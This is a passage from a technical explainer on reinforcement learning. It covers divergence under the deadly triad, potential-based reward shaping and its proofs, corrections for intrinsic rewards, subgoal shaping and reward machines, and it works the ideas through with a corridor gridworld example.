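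An agent that learned from every step of its own path would avoid this. Suppose that from the second state it has a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of ending the episode. It then makes an average of ten updates from the second state per episode. In an episode with ten such updates, the nine that stay each multiply w by 0.96, and the last multiplies it by 0.6. Together with the factor of 1.08 from the first step, these updates reduce w to 45% of its starting value. Updates from the second state lower its inflated value because no reward follows, but off-policy data can leave those updates out.

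The "deadly triad" is the combination of bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy learning. Removing any one of them would solve the problem in this example. A Monte Carlo target would be 0, a table would let the agent raise the first value without changing the second, and on-policy data would include the second state often enough. But each is hard to give up. Large tasks need approximation, bootstrapping saves time and data, and an agent that replays old episodes or learns from recorded behaviour learns off-policy.

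Deep Q-networks (DQN) learn to play Atari games even though they combine all three, using Q-learning with a neural network and replayed experience. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 games, with 336 settings per game. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. No run diverged to infinity, but with plain Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced values above 100 at some point. Estimates often exceeded a million before returning to plausible values.

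Q-learning also tends to overestimate, because its maximum over actions favours estimates that happen to be too high, as the maximum over subgoals did in Transitive RL. If two actions are both worth 0.5 and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, the higher of the two averages 0.55. When the experimenters corrected for this overestimation alone, the share of runs with impossible values fell to 33%. The most stable variants computed their targets with a target network, a copy of the network that changes only occasionally, so that an update can't immediately raise its own target. Longer n-step returns also helped. Larger networks were less stable, although the experimenters had expected them to behave more like tables.

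A target network alone does not guarantee convergence. In the two-state example, it only delays the divergence, because the copy eventually takes on the larger weight. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) proves that several linear off-policy methods, including a form of Q-learning, converge if the designer adds a penalty on large weights and limits how the target network changes. However, the penalty shifts the solution.

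Normalisation may be a simpler remedy. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) studies layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network to keep their overall size bounded whatever the input. The runaway growth in the two-state example depended on the second state having a larger feature than the first. Bounding the features limits how far an update to one state can raise the value of the next. The paper proves that a sufficiently wide network with layer normalisation and a small penalty on its weights meets a condition for TD learning to converge, even off-policy and without a target network or stored experience. In Baird's counterexample, a seven-state task designed to make TD learning diverge, most of the stability came from normalisation, and the penalty made little difference on its own. A heavy penalty would also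 stabilise learning, but by pulling all values towards zero.

Gallici and colleagues used this result to build PQN, a version of Q-learning without the target network or the large store of past experience. It learns instead from many copies of the environment running in parallel. On the 57 Atari games, PQN matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN, while training about 50 times faster. It reached human-level scores in 40 of the games and fell short mainly in those that are hard to explore, a problem that stability can't fix. PQN also did much better with a λ of 0.65 than with one-step targets, so one-step bootstrapping still hurt performance after it was stabilised.

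### Errors that build up over long tasks

Values can stay finite and still be badly wrong far from the goal. Suppose every update in a long chain overshoots by a small amount b. The state next to the goal is then wrong by b. The state before it inherits γb and adds its own b, and so on, which gives

error n steps from the goal = b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

If each update overshoots by b = 0.01, V(0) in the corridor would be too high by 0.047, or 8%. In a chain of 1,024 steps with γ = 0.999, the error at the start is 641 times b. With 64-step returns and the same overshoot per update, value would reach the start in only 16 updates, and the error there would be about 10 times b.

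*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this happens in practice with a task called a combination lock. It resembles the harsher version of the corridor, in which every wrong step sends the agent back to the start. The agent had to memorise which of two actions was correct in each state, in chains of 256 to 4,096 states. The training data covered all states evenly, so exploration played no part. As the chain grew longer, one-step DQN's performance fell faster than that of a version with 64-step returns. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had far larger errors in its Q-values, and these grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. A designer watching only the TD error would have missed the problem, because TD error measures whether neighbouring estimates agree, not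 whether they are right.

The main experiments tested whether more data would help. The agents learned offline in four simulated robot tasks: moving several cubes with a robot arm, the two button puzzles, and the humanoid maze. The puzzles and maze were later used to test Transitive RL. The datasets ranged from one million to one billion steps, and the largest was about a thousand times the usual size. The experimenters also made the tasks easier, for example by giving the agents exact positions instead of camera images.

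None of four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the cubes, even with a billion steps of data. On several tasks, success levelled off far below 100%. Making the networks up to 35 times larger, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. The data were good enough, since the same methods solved versions with fewer objects using data from the same source. In the maze, the best of the four methods was one that doesn't bootstrap.

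Park and colleagues then shortened the chain in two ways. Replacing one-step targets with n-step returns, and changing nothing else, greatly improved results on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into one part that chooses a nearby subgoal and another that selects actions to reach it helped on different tasks, including the cubes. Their method, SHARSA, does both. It proposes several subgoals that resemble what happened next in the data, picks the one with the highest learned value, and imitates the recorded actions that led to such a subgoal. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, though neither mastered them all.

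These results are strong evidence that long chains of bootstrapping hurt, but they don't prove that the limit is fundamental. Park and colleagues acknowledge that one-step learning might work with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, but they judged that this would take an impractical amount of computation. A drawback of shorter horizons is that SHARSA, like n-step returns, assumes the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal within each short stretch.

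*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training only on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies impossible to tell apart, even in simple tasks without randomness and with unlimited data. Suppose picking up a key leads to a reward ten steps later, and the agent learns only from the rewards within three-step segments. No segment contains both the key and the reward, so more segments won't help. A value estimate at the end of each segment can supply the missing information, but each estimate reintroduces some bootstrapping error. The paper presents its result as a complement to the scaling experiments, since shortening the horizon can help in many tasks and still be unsafe in some.

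### Correct values for the given reward

Even when every condition holds, the estimates are only guaranteed to become correct for the reward the agent receives. The contraction argument works for any bounded reward, because r cancels out of the comparison between true and estimated values. If a bonus for entering the doorway makes walking in and out forever yield the highest return, Q-learning will converge to values that favour doing so, and its TD error will fall to zero.

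## Which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A bonus for entering the doorway can trap the agent because it pays for every arrival and charges nothing for leaving. Potential-based shaping adds the missing charge. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and each step earns the discounted new potential minus the old one:

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward F to the task reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The designer can choose any potential, even a misleading one, and doesn't need to know how the environment works.

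### The corridor with a potential

Suppose the potential is 0.5 in cells 3 to 5, which run from the doorway to the last cell before the goal, and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the shaping reward for each step when γ = 0.9.

| Step between cells | 0 and 1, or 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 (doorway) | 3 and 4, or 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To the right | 0 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.5 |
| To the left | 0 | −0.5 | −0.05 | None, the episode has ended |

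Stepping from cell 2 into the doorway gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Stepping back gives −0.5 one step later, which is 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45 when discounted to the start of the loop. The shaping rewards from these loops therefore add up to zero, however many times the agent goes in and out.

If the agent walks straight from cell 0 to cell 6, its discounted shaping rewards are 0.3645 for entering the doorway, −0.0365 and −0.0328 for the next two steps, and −0.2952 for the last one. These also add up to zero. The agent gets the task reward only if it reaches the goal, so walking there is still the best policy.

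The shaping rewards around a loop don't always add up to zero. An agent that starts at the doorway, steps back and returns gets −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.45 = −0.095. With negative potentials, the total can be positive. An agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −1 gets −0.9 + 1 = 0.1 on every step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the actual guarantee is that no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. The agent that stands still collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + … = 1 in total, but every other policy also collects a total of 1 in shaping rewards from that state.

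### Two proofs

One proof adds up the shaping rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every later potential, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only two terms remain:

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

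If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Shaping therefore lowers the return of every path from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

The other proof starts from the Bellman equation for the best policy, written for Q, and subtracts Φ(s) from both sides:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ] − Φ(s)

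Now add γΦ(s′) outside the maximum and subtract Φ(s′) inside it. This changes nothing, because Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′:

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

If Q′ stands for Q − Φ, this becomes

Q′(s,a) = E[ r + F(s,s′) + γ max over a′ of Q′(s′,a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the shaping reward added. The Bellman operator is a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, and the optimal Q-values of the shaped task must be Q − Φ. At the doorway, shaping lowers the Q-value of stepping right from 0.81 to 0.31 and that of stepping left from 0.656 to 0.156. Both fall by 0.5, so the agent still goes right.

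In lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) notes that the same identity holds for any fixed policy. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task is therefore nearly optimal for the original. This matters because agents rarely learn an optimal policy.

Klassen also considers a potential equal to the true value of each state under the best policy. The optimal values of the shaped task are then zero everywhere. In the corridor, every step to the right would earn a combined reward of 0, and stepping left from the doorway would earn 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. The agent would learn of each mistake immediately, without waiting for value to travel back from the goal. A designer who knew the true values wouldn't need reinforcement learning, but even a rough estimate of them may make a useful potential.

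### Why no other form is always safe

Conversely, if a shaping reward is not potential-based, adding it changes the optimal policy for some combination of transitions and task rewards. Parr (2024) introduces the idea in the lecture slides *Shaping*, using loops in a task without discounting. A potential-based F sums to zero around every loop, because the agent ends at the same potential it started from.

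Conversely, if F adds up to zero around every loop, then F is potential-based. Any two routes from one state to another must have the same total, because adding the same return route to either one makes a loop that adds up to zero. The designer can therefore pick a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total of F along any route from there to s, which makes F a difference of potentials. So if F is not potential-based, some loop has a nonzero total. If that total is positive, one can construct a task in which the agent earns more by going round the loop than by reaching the goal.

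Bahrpeyma points out that the converse claims only that no form of added reward other than a potential-based one is safe in all possible environments, so other forms can still be safe in some. For example, a plain bonus of 0.1 for entering the doorway is not potential-based, but it does no harm in the corridor, where the goal is three steps beyond the doorway. It would still do no harm if the goal were eight steps beyond, but at nine steps the agent would do better to turn round and collect the bonus again.

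A designer who knows the task can therefore use a wider range of rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task. One such change, which works in every task, is multiplying all rewards by the same positive number.

### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as adding that potential to the starting Q-values. He compared two agents that store their Q-values in a table. The first starts with Q₀(s,a) and receives the shaping reward. The second starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. If both have the same experiences, their Q-values change by the same amount at every update.

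The proof is by induction. Let Δ(s,a) be the total change so far in the first agent's value for a state and action. Before any learning, Δ is zero for both agents. Now suppose both agents still have the same Δ after some number of updates, and both experience a step from s to s′ with reward r. The first agent's TD error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of [Q₀(s′,a′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Δ(s,a)

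The second agent's TD error is

r + γ max over a′ of [Q₀(s′,a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′,a′)] − Q₀(s,a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s,a)

Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are then identical. Both agents therefore change the same value by the same amount, so they have the same Δ after this update too.

The second agent's Q-values in each state s are higher by Φ(s), but this doesn't affect its behaviour if it chooses actions by comparing their values. The greedy policy does this, and so do the two most common ways of exploring, which are to pick a random action occasionally (ε-greedy) or to favour actions according to how much higher their values are (softmax). Wiewiora adds that the equivalence extends to Sarsa, other TD methods and eligibility traces.

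This is another reason a potential can't change what the agent finally learns, since Q-learning with a table converges to the same values from any starting point if the conditions for convergence are met. A designer who uses a table can therefore skip the shaping reward and set the starting values instead. A bad potential can still cause trouble, because starting values affect how the agent explores and how soon it first finds the goal. Wiewiora thought that shaping might still be useful when there are too many states for a table, since a designer can define a potential in more detail than the agent's own value function can express.

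### Why the potential must be zero at the end

The telescoping proof assumed that the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero. In an episode that ends after N steps it doesn't. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the difference:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) can't affect the agent's choices, but the final potential can, because the agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends.

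In an example from Grześ, an agent in the starting state can take one action to reach exit 1, which has a task reward of 0, or another to reach exit 2, which has a task reward of 100. The potential is 0 at the starting state, 1,000 at exit 1 and 10 at exit 2. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 900 for taking exit 1 and 100 + 9 = 109 for taking exit 2, so it learns to take the wrong exit. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

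Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends solves this problem. Both exits then have a shaping reward of 0, and exit 2 is better by 100 to 0. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero instead, but this only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the exits may have different potentials.

In the corridor, this rule gives the step into the goal a shaping reward of −0.5. This cancels the shaping reward the agent received for entering the doorway, and the total reward for the step is still positive, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The rule also applies when a program stops an episode after a fixed number of steps. The agent's state at that moment must count as having zero potential, although it can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

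### Potentials over actions and changing potentials

A designer may know that a particular action is good without being able to say how promising each state is. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore extended the method in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state:

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a)

The shaped Q-values are then Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a), so the potential no longer lowers the values of all actions in a state equally. Suppose a designer recommends stepping right at the doorway by giving that action a potential of 0.2 and stepping left a potential of 0. The shaped values are 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61 for right and 0.656 for left, so a greedy agent would go left, against the advice. To keep the best behaviour unchanged, the agent must add Φ(s,a) back whenever it compares actions.

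Potentials can also change during training, for example as a program gathers data about which states are promising. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this preserves the optimal policies if the program uses the potential of each state at the time the agent arrives there:

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t)

Here t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The sum still telescopes because the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. The proof doesn't require the potential to stop changing before the agent's learning can converge, though some researchers had thought this was necessary. Devlin and Kudenko also ran experiments with random potentials that never stopped changing.

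Shaping with a potential that changes during training is not equivalent to adding a potential to the agent's starting values. If the doorway's potential rises from 0.5 to 0.7 during training, an agent that steps into it from cell 2 receives an added reward of 0.63 instead of 0.45. The rise would not affect an agent that only had the original potential in its starting values. For a single agent, this difference affects exploration but not the optimal policy.

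When several agents learn together, potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. But shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach.

### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

People often find it easier to give advice as a reward, such as "1 point for every step to the right", than as a potential. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to convert any such reward automatically. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second value function, Φ(s,a), using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies the Bellman equation

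Φ(s,a) = −advice(s,a) + γE[Φ(s′,a′)]

Rearranging this gives

γE[Φ(s′,a′)] − Φ(s,a) = advice(s,a)

The left side is the average shaping reward, so the agent receives the advice on average, and the reward is still a difference of potentials.

They tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid in which the agent had to walk from one corner to the opposite one. The advice gave a reward for every step right or down. When they added this reward directly to the task reward, the agent learned to go round in circles to collect more of it, and its performance got worse over time. When they converted the advice into a potential, the agent learned much faster than it did without advice.

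Because the potential depends on actions, the agent should add it back when choosing between them. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent only needs to add back the potential's initial values, so no correction would be necessary if these were zero. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found that this is wrong because the argument only works for the first state and action the agent visits. After that, the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by the current potential, not the initial one.

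The error matters because the current potential is roughly the negative of the long-term value of following the advice. Subtracting this potential from Q adds the value of the advice, so the agent maximises the task reward plus the advice, which the method was supposed to prevent. The earlier experiments used only helpful advice, so they did not reveal this.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method with harmful advice on a four-cell grid, where reaching the goal earned 1 and each advised step away from it also earned 1. The agent failed to learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration. When they corrected the method by adding back the current potential, the agent learned it. But with helpful advice, an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one with no advice. They explain that the potential becomes more negative as the agent learns about the advice, so the agent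 adds back a more negative number than the one in its earlier shaping rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) is a simpler method. The agent learns Q from the task reward alone and keeps the value of the advice separate. It combines the two when it chooses an action, but gradually reduces the advice's weight to zero. In experiments, PIES learned the optimal policy with harmful advice and learned faster with helpful advice. Its guarantee comes from eventually ignoring the advice, so the designer has to decide how quickly that should happen. The experiments used a fast decline for harmful advice and a slow one for helpful advice, but a designer may not know in advance which kind they have.

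### Rewards for curiosity

Many agents receive intrinsic rewards, which encourage exploration by rewarding things like visiting unfamiliar states. Such a reward falls as a state becomes familiar, so it depends on the agent's whole history. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, extended the theorem to potentials that can depend on anything, in episodes of N steps. They proved that the optimal policies stay the same if, at every time t, the expected value of

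γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

does not depend on the action the agent takes at time t. Earlier versions of the theorem meet this condition by making each term independent of the action. A potential that depends only on the state does this for Φ_t, and Grześ's rule does it for Φ_N. The new condition also allows both terms to depend on the action if their effects cancel out.

Forbes and colleagues used this to build potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its intrinsic rewards during the episode, and on the last step the program subtracts them all, adjusted for discounting, so that their discounted total is zero whatever the agent does. The method requires that no intrinsic reward depends on actions the agent takes later. In two small grid tasks, PBIM prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and it sometimes sped up learning.

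The adjustment for discounting can make the final deduction very large. With γ = 0.99, taking back a reward of 0.1 from the first step requires subtracting 0.27 at the end of a 100-step episode, but about 2,300 at the end of a 1,000-step one. A later method, generalised reward matching (GRM), can take back each reward after a fixed delay instead. It leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the program takes back each reward exactly once in total, and never before giving it. In grid experiments, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) found that both PBIM and GRM led to better final policies than uncorrected intrinsic rewards. Their advantage was greatest where the uncorrected rewards most often changed the optimal policy.

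These methods did less well on a harder problem. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested them on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without help. PBIM, GRM and PIES all failed to beat the uncorrected intrinsic reward. The paper's proposed method, ADOPS, beat the uncorrected reward.

ADOPS lets the intrinsic return differ between actions but prevents it from changing which actions are best. At the doorway, stepping right is worth 0.154 more than stepping left. If the agent expects 0.1 more in intrinsic rewards from going left, right is still better overall, so ADOPS doesn't change the reward. If the agent expects 0.3 more, ADOPS lowers the reward for going left until it is slightly worse than going right. ADOPS also raises the reward for an action that is best for the task if intrinsic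 rewards would otherwise make it look worse.

ADOPS is consistent with the converse of the original theorem, which is about rewards that a designer fixes without knowing the task. ADOPS instead adjusts the reward using estimates of each action's value in the task at hand. The ideal version needs the true optimal values, but an agent that had them would already know the best actions. In practice, ADOPS uses the agent's current estimates, which may be poor early in training, when the agent most needs to explore. Bahrpeyma notes that the guarantee also assumes that training settles on stable policies.

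### Assumptions that often fail in practice

The simplest mistake, which Parr notes designers sometimes make, is to leave the discount factor out of the shaping reward. The γ there must be the same one the agent uses. Suppose the corridor's potential is 2 in cells 3 to 5, and the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent discounts with γ = 0.9. The agent gains 2 at the doorway and loses 2 at the goal, where the task reward is only 1. It loses nothing by stepping between cells 3 and 4, so its best policy is to enter the doorway and walk back and forth between those cells forever. The correct formula subtracts 0.2 for each of these steps, which removes the benefit of delaying the loss at the goal.

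Another problem arises when agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps, while the potential changes. Each stored step has a shaping reward based on the potentials of the state the agent left and the state it entered. Bahrpeyma warns that updating only one of these potentials breaks the guarantee. For example, suppose the doorway's potential rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the program updates the potentials for entering states but not for leaving them. Entering the doorway from cell 2 now gives a reward of 0.63, while leaving it still gives −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting, so each loop gives a net reward of 0.18. An agent in cell 2 would get a return of 0.95 from looping forever, but only 0.91 from walking to the goal.

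Recalculating both potentials avoids this. Each stored step then has a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the agent has to learn slightly different Q-values every time the potential changes.

Bahrpeyma also says that theory and practice often diverge on reward normalisation. Programs may divide rewards by a running estimate of their typical size, so that a neural network doesn't have to fit very large or very small numbers. Dividing by a constant leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but a changing divisor can stop the shaping rewards from cancelling. If the divisor doubles from 1 to 2 between entering the doorway and leaving it, the agent gains 0.45 and loses only 0.25. Subtracting the average reward can be worse. In a maze that gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finds the exit, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it would remove any reason to hurry.

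A learned potential won't automatically be zero where an episode ends, so the program has to make it zero there. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates, the proof applies to a larger process whose state includes those estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions that this does not establish that the original task's optimal policies are unchanged.

Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the optimal policies stay the same, not that an agent will find one. Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change the optimal policies, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that it can make shaping more effective, because how well the shaping rewards guide exploration depends on the agent's initial Q-values.

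## How are subgoals turned into a shaping reward?

Any potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so the practical problem is to find one that speeds up learning. The ideal potential equals the true value of each state, because the agent is then penalised immediately for every mistake. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar ideal by studying the reward horizon, which is how long an agent must wait before it can judge an action accurately. The horizon shrinks to a single step if each shaping reward equals the value gained from the old state to the new one.

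A designer who has only a list of subgoals can use a potential that approximates the value function. Value rises as the agent gets closer to the goal, so the potential should rise whenever the agent reaches a subgoal. It should also stay high afterwards, because the agent has kept its progress.

### Flags collected in order

Ng, Harada and Russell tried subgoal-based shaping in a gridworld that Klassen describes. The agent has to visit four numbered flags in order and then go to the goal. Each step gives a reward of -1, there is no discounting, and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The state includes the flags collected so far, because the agent's position alone doesn't determine which flag comes next.

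If n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

Φ = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t

The task has five legs, one to each flag and one to the goal. An agent with n flags has 5 − n legs left, including the current one, and is on average halfway through it, which accounts for the 0.5. The minus sign is there because each remaining step gives a reward of −1.

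With t = 50, the potential starts at −45, rises to −35, −25, −15 and −5 as the agent collects the flags, and is 0 at the goal. The agent therefore gets a shaping reward of 10 for each flag, 5 for the goal and 0 for every other step. The total is 45 for every complete route, so a longer route earns no extra shaping reward.

This estimate doesn't account for the agent's position within a leg, so Ng, Harada and Russell also tried a more finely tuned one. Both potentials substantially reduced learning time compared with no shaping. In a grid without flags, they used the negative of the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential, because a step towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress on average.

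### Why the potential has to stay high

If only the subgoal itself has a high potential, the shaping reward penalises the agent as much for continuing from there towards the goal as for turning back. Suppose the corridor's doorway has a potential of 0.5 and every other cell has 0. With γ = 0.9, the agent gets 0.45 for entering the doorway and −0.5 for leaving it in either direction.

By Wiewiora's equivalence, the agent behaves as if its Q-values started at 0.5 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Suppose its learning rate is 1 and it hasn't yet found the goal. Entering the doorway from cell 2 raises Q(2, right) to 0.45. Stepping right from the doorway leads to cell 4, where all values are 0, so Q(3, right) falls to 0. Stepping left leads to cell 2, so Q(3, left) falls only to 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405. Once the agent has tried both actions, it prefers to go back to cell 2.

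If cells 3 to 5 all have a potential of 0.5, the same experiences give 0.45 for stepping right and 0.405 for stepping left, so the agent prefers to continue. Both potentials preserve the optimal policy, but the one that drops after the doorway initially steers the agent away from that policy.

### Subgoals chosen by people

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, used a potential that rises by a fixed amount with each subgoal:

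Φ = η × number of subgoals achieved so far, in order

The designer chooses η. This potential depends on the agent's history as well as its position. An agent that goes through a doorway and later returns to the first room should still have a potential of η, even though it is back where it started. Okudo and Yamada therefore extended the invariance proof to potentials that depend on all the states visited so far. The proof compares actions that follow the same history, but an agent that stores only one value per position mixes visits with different subgoal counts. It is safer to make the count part of the state, as in the flag gridworld.

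People supplied the subgoals, on the assumption that naming a few states is easier than demonstrating a whole task. Ten participants each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms and two on a pinball board, where the agent steers a ball past obstacles. In the rooms, half of the participants put a subgoal in a hallway. On the board, participants tended to choose gaps between obstacles and points where the route branches.

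Five other people described in words how a robot arm should pick up an object and move it to a target. The instructions they received included the sentence "Please teach behavior like you would teach your child", because some people in a preliminary trial hadn't known how to teach a robot. All five gave the same two subgoals, first reaching a position from which the arm could grasp the object, and then grasping it.

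The experiments compared these subgoals with random ones, with no shaping, and with a potential that is high only at the subgoals. The table gives the average training time needed to reach a given standard.

| Task and standard | People's subgoals | Random subgoals | No shaping | High only at subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms: episodes until a run takes under 50 steps | 36 | 38 | 54 | 376 |
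| Pinball: episodes until a run takes under 1,000 steps | 64 | 72 | 101 | 92 |
| Robot arm: training epochs until 60% success | 75 | 175 | 110 | 189 |

The strongest evidence is against the potential that drops after each subgoal. After 1,000 episodes in the four rooms, agents using it took an average of 552 steps, compared with 19 for agents using the count and 25 for those without shaping. The evidence that shaping with people's subgoals beats no shaping is weaker, because the difference was statistically significant in pinball but not in the four rooms or with the robot arm.

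Results also depended heavily on η. The best values were 0.01 in the four rooms and 100 in pinball, each a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. In the four rooms, η = 1 could make learning worse, and 0.01 was the smallest value tested, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

Okudo and Yamada's published procedure doesn't set the potential to zero when an episode ends, so an agent that has reached more subgoals by then earns slightly more reward. In the four-rooms task, two subgoals add at most 0.02 to a goal reward of 1. With their γ of 0.99, this isn't enough to justify even a two-step detour, but a larger η could change the best route.

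### Reward machines

A simple count can't describe a task with branches, alternative orders or ways to fail. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) represents such tasks with a small automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A separate program detects events such as "the agent has picked up coffee", and each event can move the machine to a new state and produce a reward. Each machine state encodes how far the agent has advanced towards the goal (*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, 2026). Standard algorithms such as Q-learning can therefore learn the task if they treat the environment's state and the machine's state as a single state.

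One example is an agent that must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine has three states: "no coffee", "has coffee" and "finished". Delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and finishes the task. Stepping on a decoration also finishes the task but earns nothing.

The designer can calculate a value for each machine state before the agent takes a single step, by treating every event as an action that the agent could choose:

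v(u) = max over events of [ reward + γv(next machine state) ]

Here u is the current machine state. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0 for "finished", 1 for "has coffee" and 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "no coffee". This calculation is called value iteration because in general it repeats the update until the values stop changing.

The obvious potential is v itself, but Toro Icarte and colleagues use −v. The table shows the shaping rewards for both.

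| Change in the machine | Task reward | Shaping with Φ = v | Shaping with Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in "no coffee" | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Agent picks up coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in "has coffee" | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent delivers coffee | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Agent breaks a decoration before getting coffee | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent breaks a decoration while carrying coffee | 0 | −1 | 1 |

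With Φ = v, picking up and delivering coffee each give a combined reward of 0, and everything else gives a negative one. With Φ = −v, the agent earns more per step once it has coffee, which Toro Icarte and colleagues describe as an incentive to get it. But the agent gets 0 for picking up the coffee, less than the 0.09 it gets for waiting, so the higher reward comes only on later steps. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that Φ = v also works in practice and produces shaping rewards that are easier to interpret.

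The agent's starting values may explain why the negative version worked. In their gridworld experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every Q-value at 2 to encourage exploration. By Wiewiora's equivalence, shaping with −v has the same effect as lowering the starting values in this example to 1.1 before the agent has coffee and 1.0 afterwards. No true value is above 1, so these lower starting values still encourage exploration, but they are much closer to the true values than 2 is. Shaping with +v would instead raise the starting values from 2 to 2.9 and 3.0.

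With −v as the potential, an agent immediately earns 0.9 or 1 for breaking a decoration, which could mislead it early in training. The best policy doesn't change, because an agent that waited forever without coffee would also collect a discounted total of 0.9. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they can't give bad endings a different potential, because the guarantee requires all endings to have the same one.

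The machine's values also ignore distance. Every event counts as one step away, so "no coffee" has a value of 0.9 however far away the coffee is. If fetching and delivering it took 40 steps, the true value at the start would be 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. The agent also gets the same shaping reward for every step it takes without coffee, so the shaping doesn't help it find the coffee. Shaping with the machine's values improved Q-learning in two gridworlds. In a continuous environment where the agent had to touch moving balls of particular colours, shaping made every method worse when one agent learned ten tasks together.

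### Potentials learned during training

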